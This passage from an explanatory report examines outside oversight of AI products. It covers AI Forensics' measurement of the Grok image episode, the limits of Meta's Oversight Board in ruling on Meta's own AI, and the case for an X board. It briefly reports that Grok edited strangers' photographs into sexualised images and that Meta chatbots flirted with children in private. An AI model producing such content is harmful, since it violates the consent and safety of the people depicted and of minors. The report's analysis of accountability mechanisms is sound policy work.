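Outside measurement may already have shortened the Grok episode. AI Forensics published its first analysis on 5 January 2026, and X restricted the image features three or four days later. Governments and victims were also complaining, so the analysis wasn't the only pressure on X, but it did show that the problem went far beyond a few shocking examples. With the same kind of data in the summer of 2025, researchers could have shown this before the surge.

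### Has Meta's Oversight Board ruled on Meta's own AI?

An outside body, rather than the company, could decide whether the company's AI has broken the rules. The closest existing model is the Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's decision to remove or keep a post. Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless that would break the law.

The Board does not appear to have ruled on anything Meta's own AI produced. Its 2026 ruling on a sexualised deepfake concerned a video a user had posted on Instagram. Meta left the video up because the woman shown had not reported it herself. The Board ordered Meta to remove it and found that AI-made sexualised impersonation is non-consensual by default. It also urged Meta and other developers of language models to build in safeguards, but Meta does not have to follow that recommendation.

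The Board came a little closer in another case about a user's post. It was concerned that Meta did not consistently add digital watermarks to content from its own AI tools, according to Tech Edition's *Oversight Board urges Meta to introduce new rules for AI-generated content*. The Board also tested ten models, including one of Meta's, but that test was research, as is its project on chatbots for teenagers, *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds* (2026).

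One reason for the gap is the Oversight Board's bylaws, last revised in June 2025 (Oversight Board, 2025). People can appeal about posts, photographs, videos and comments, but not messages, and Meta decides whether to open new features to review. The Board therefore probably could not have taken up the chatbots that flirted with children in private. A public comment written by Meta's AI might qualify, because the list does not specify who must have written it. Only people with an active Facebook or Instagram account can appeal, which excludes some victims.

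The Board's influence on Meta's policies is mixed. In 2024 it recommended that Meta treat the use of AI in a sexual image as a sign that the person shown had not consented. Meta extended its rules to AI-made images but did not adopt that principle. By September 2026 the Board was criticizing Meta's deepfake rules, as Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

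Meta also pays for the Board. It cannot take back the money it has already given, which protects the Board in the short term, but it decides how much to give next. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* says the Board "exists at the whim of its creator". The Board acknowledges in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that other companies have not followed Meta's example. The Board wants to work with them, but by April 2026 Meta had not agreed to this, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

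X would therefore need its own board, and either Musk would have to agree to it or a legislature would have to require it. The board would also have to work quickly. Meta's Board has up to 30 days for an urgent case, so if X had referred Grok's pictures to a similar body on 28 December, the ruling might not have come until 27 January, almost two weeks after X introduced its own block. A ruling in the summer of 2025 that Grok's edits of strangers' photographs broke X's rules would have given X months to change the feature before the surge.
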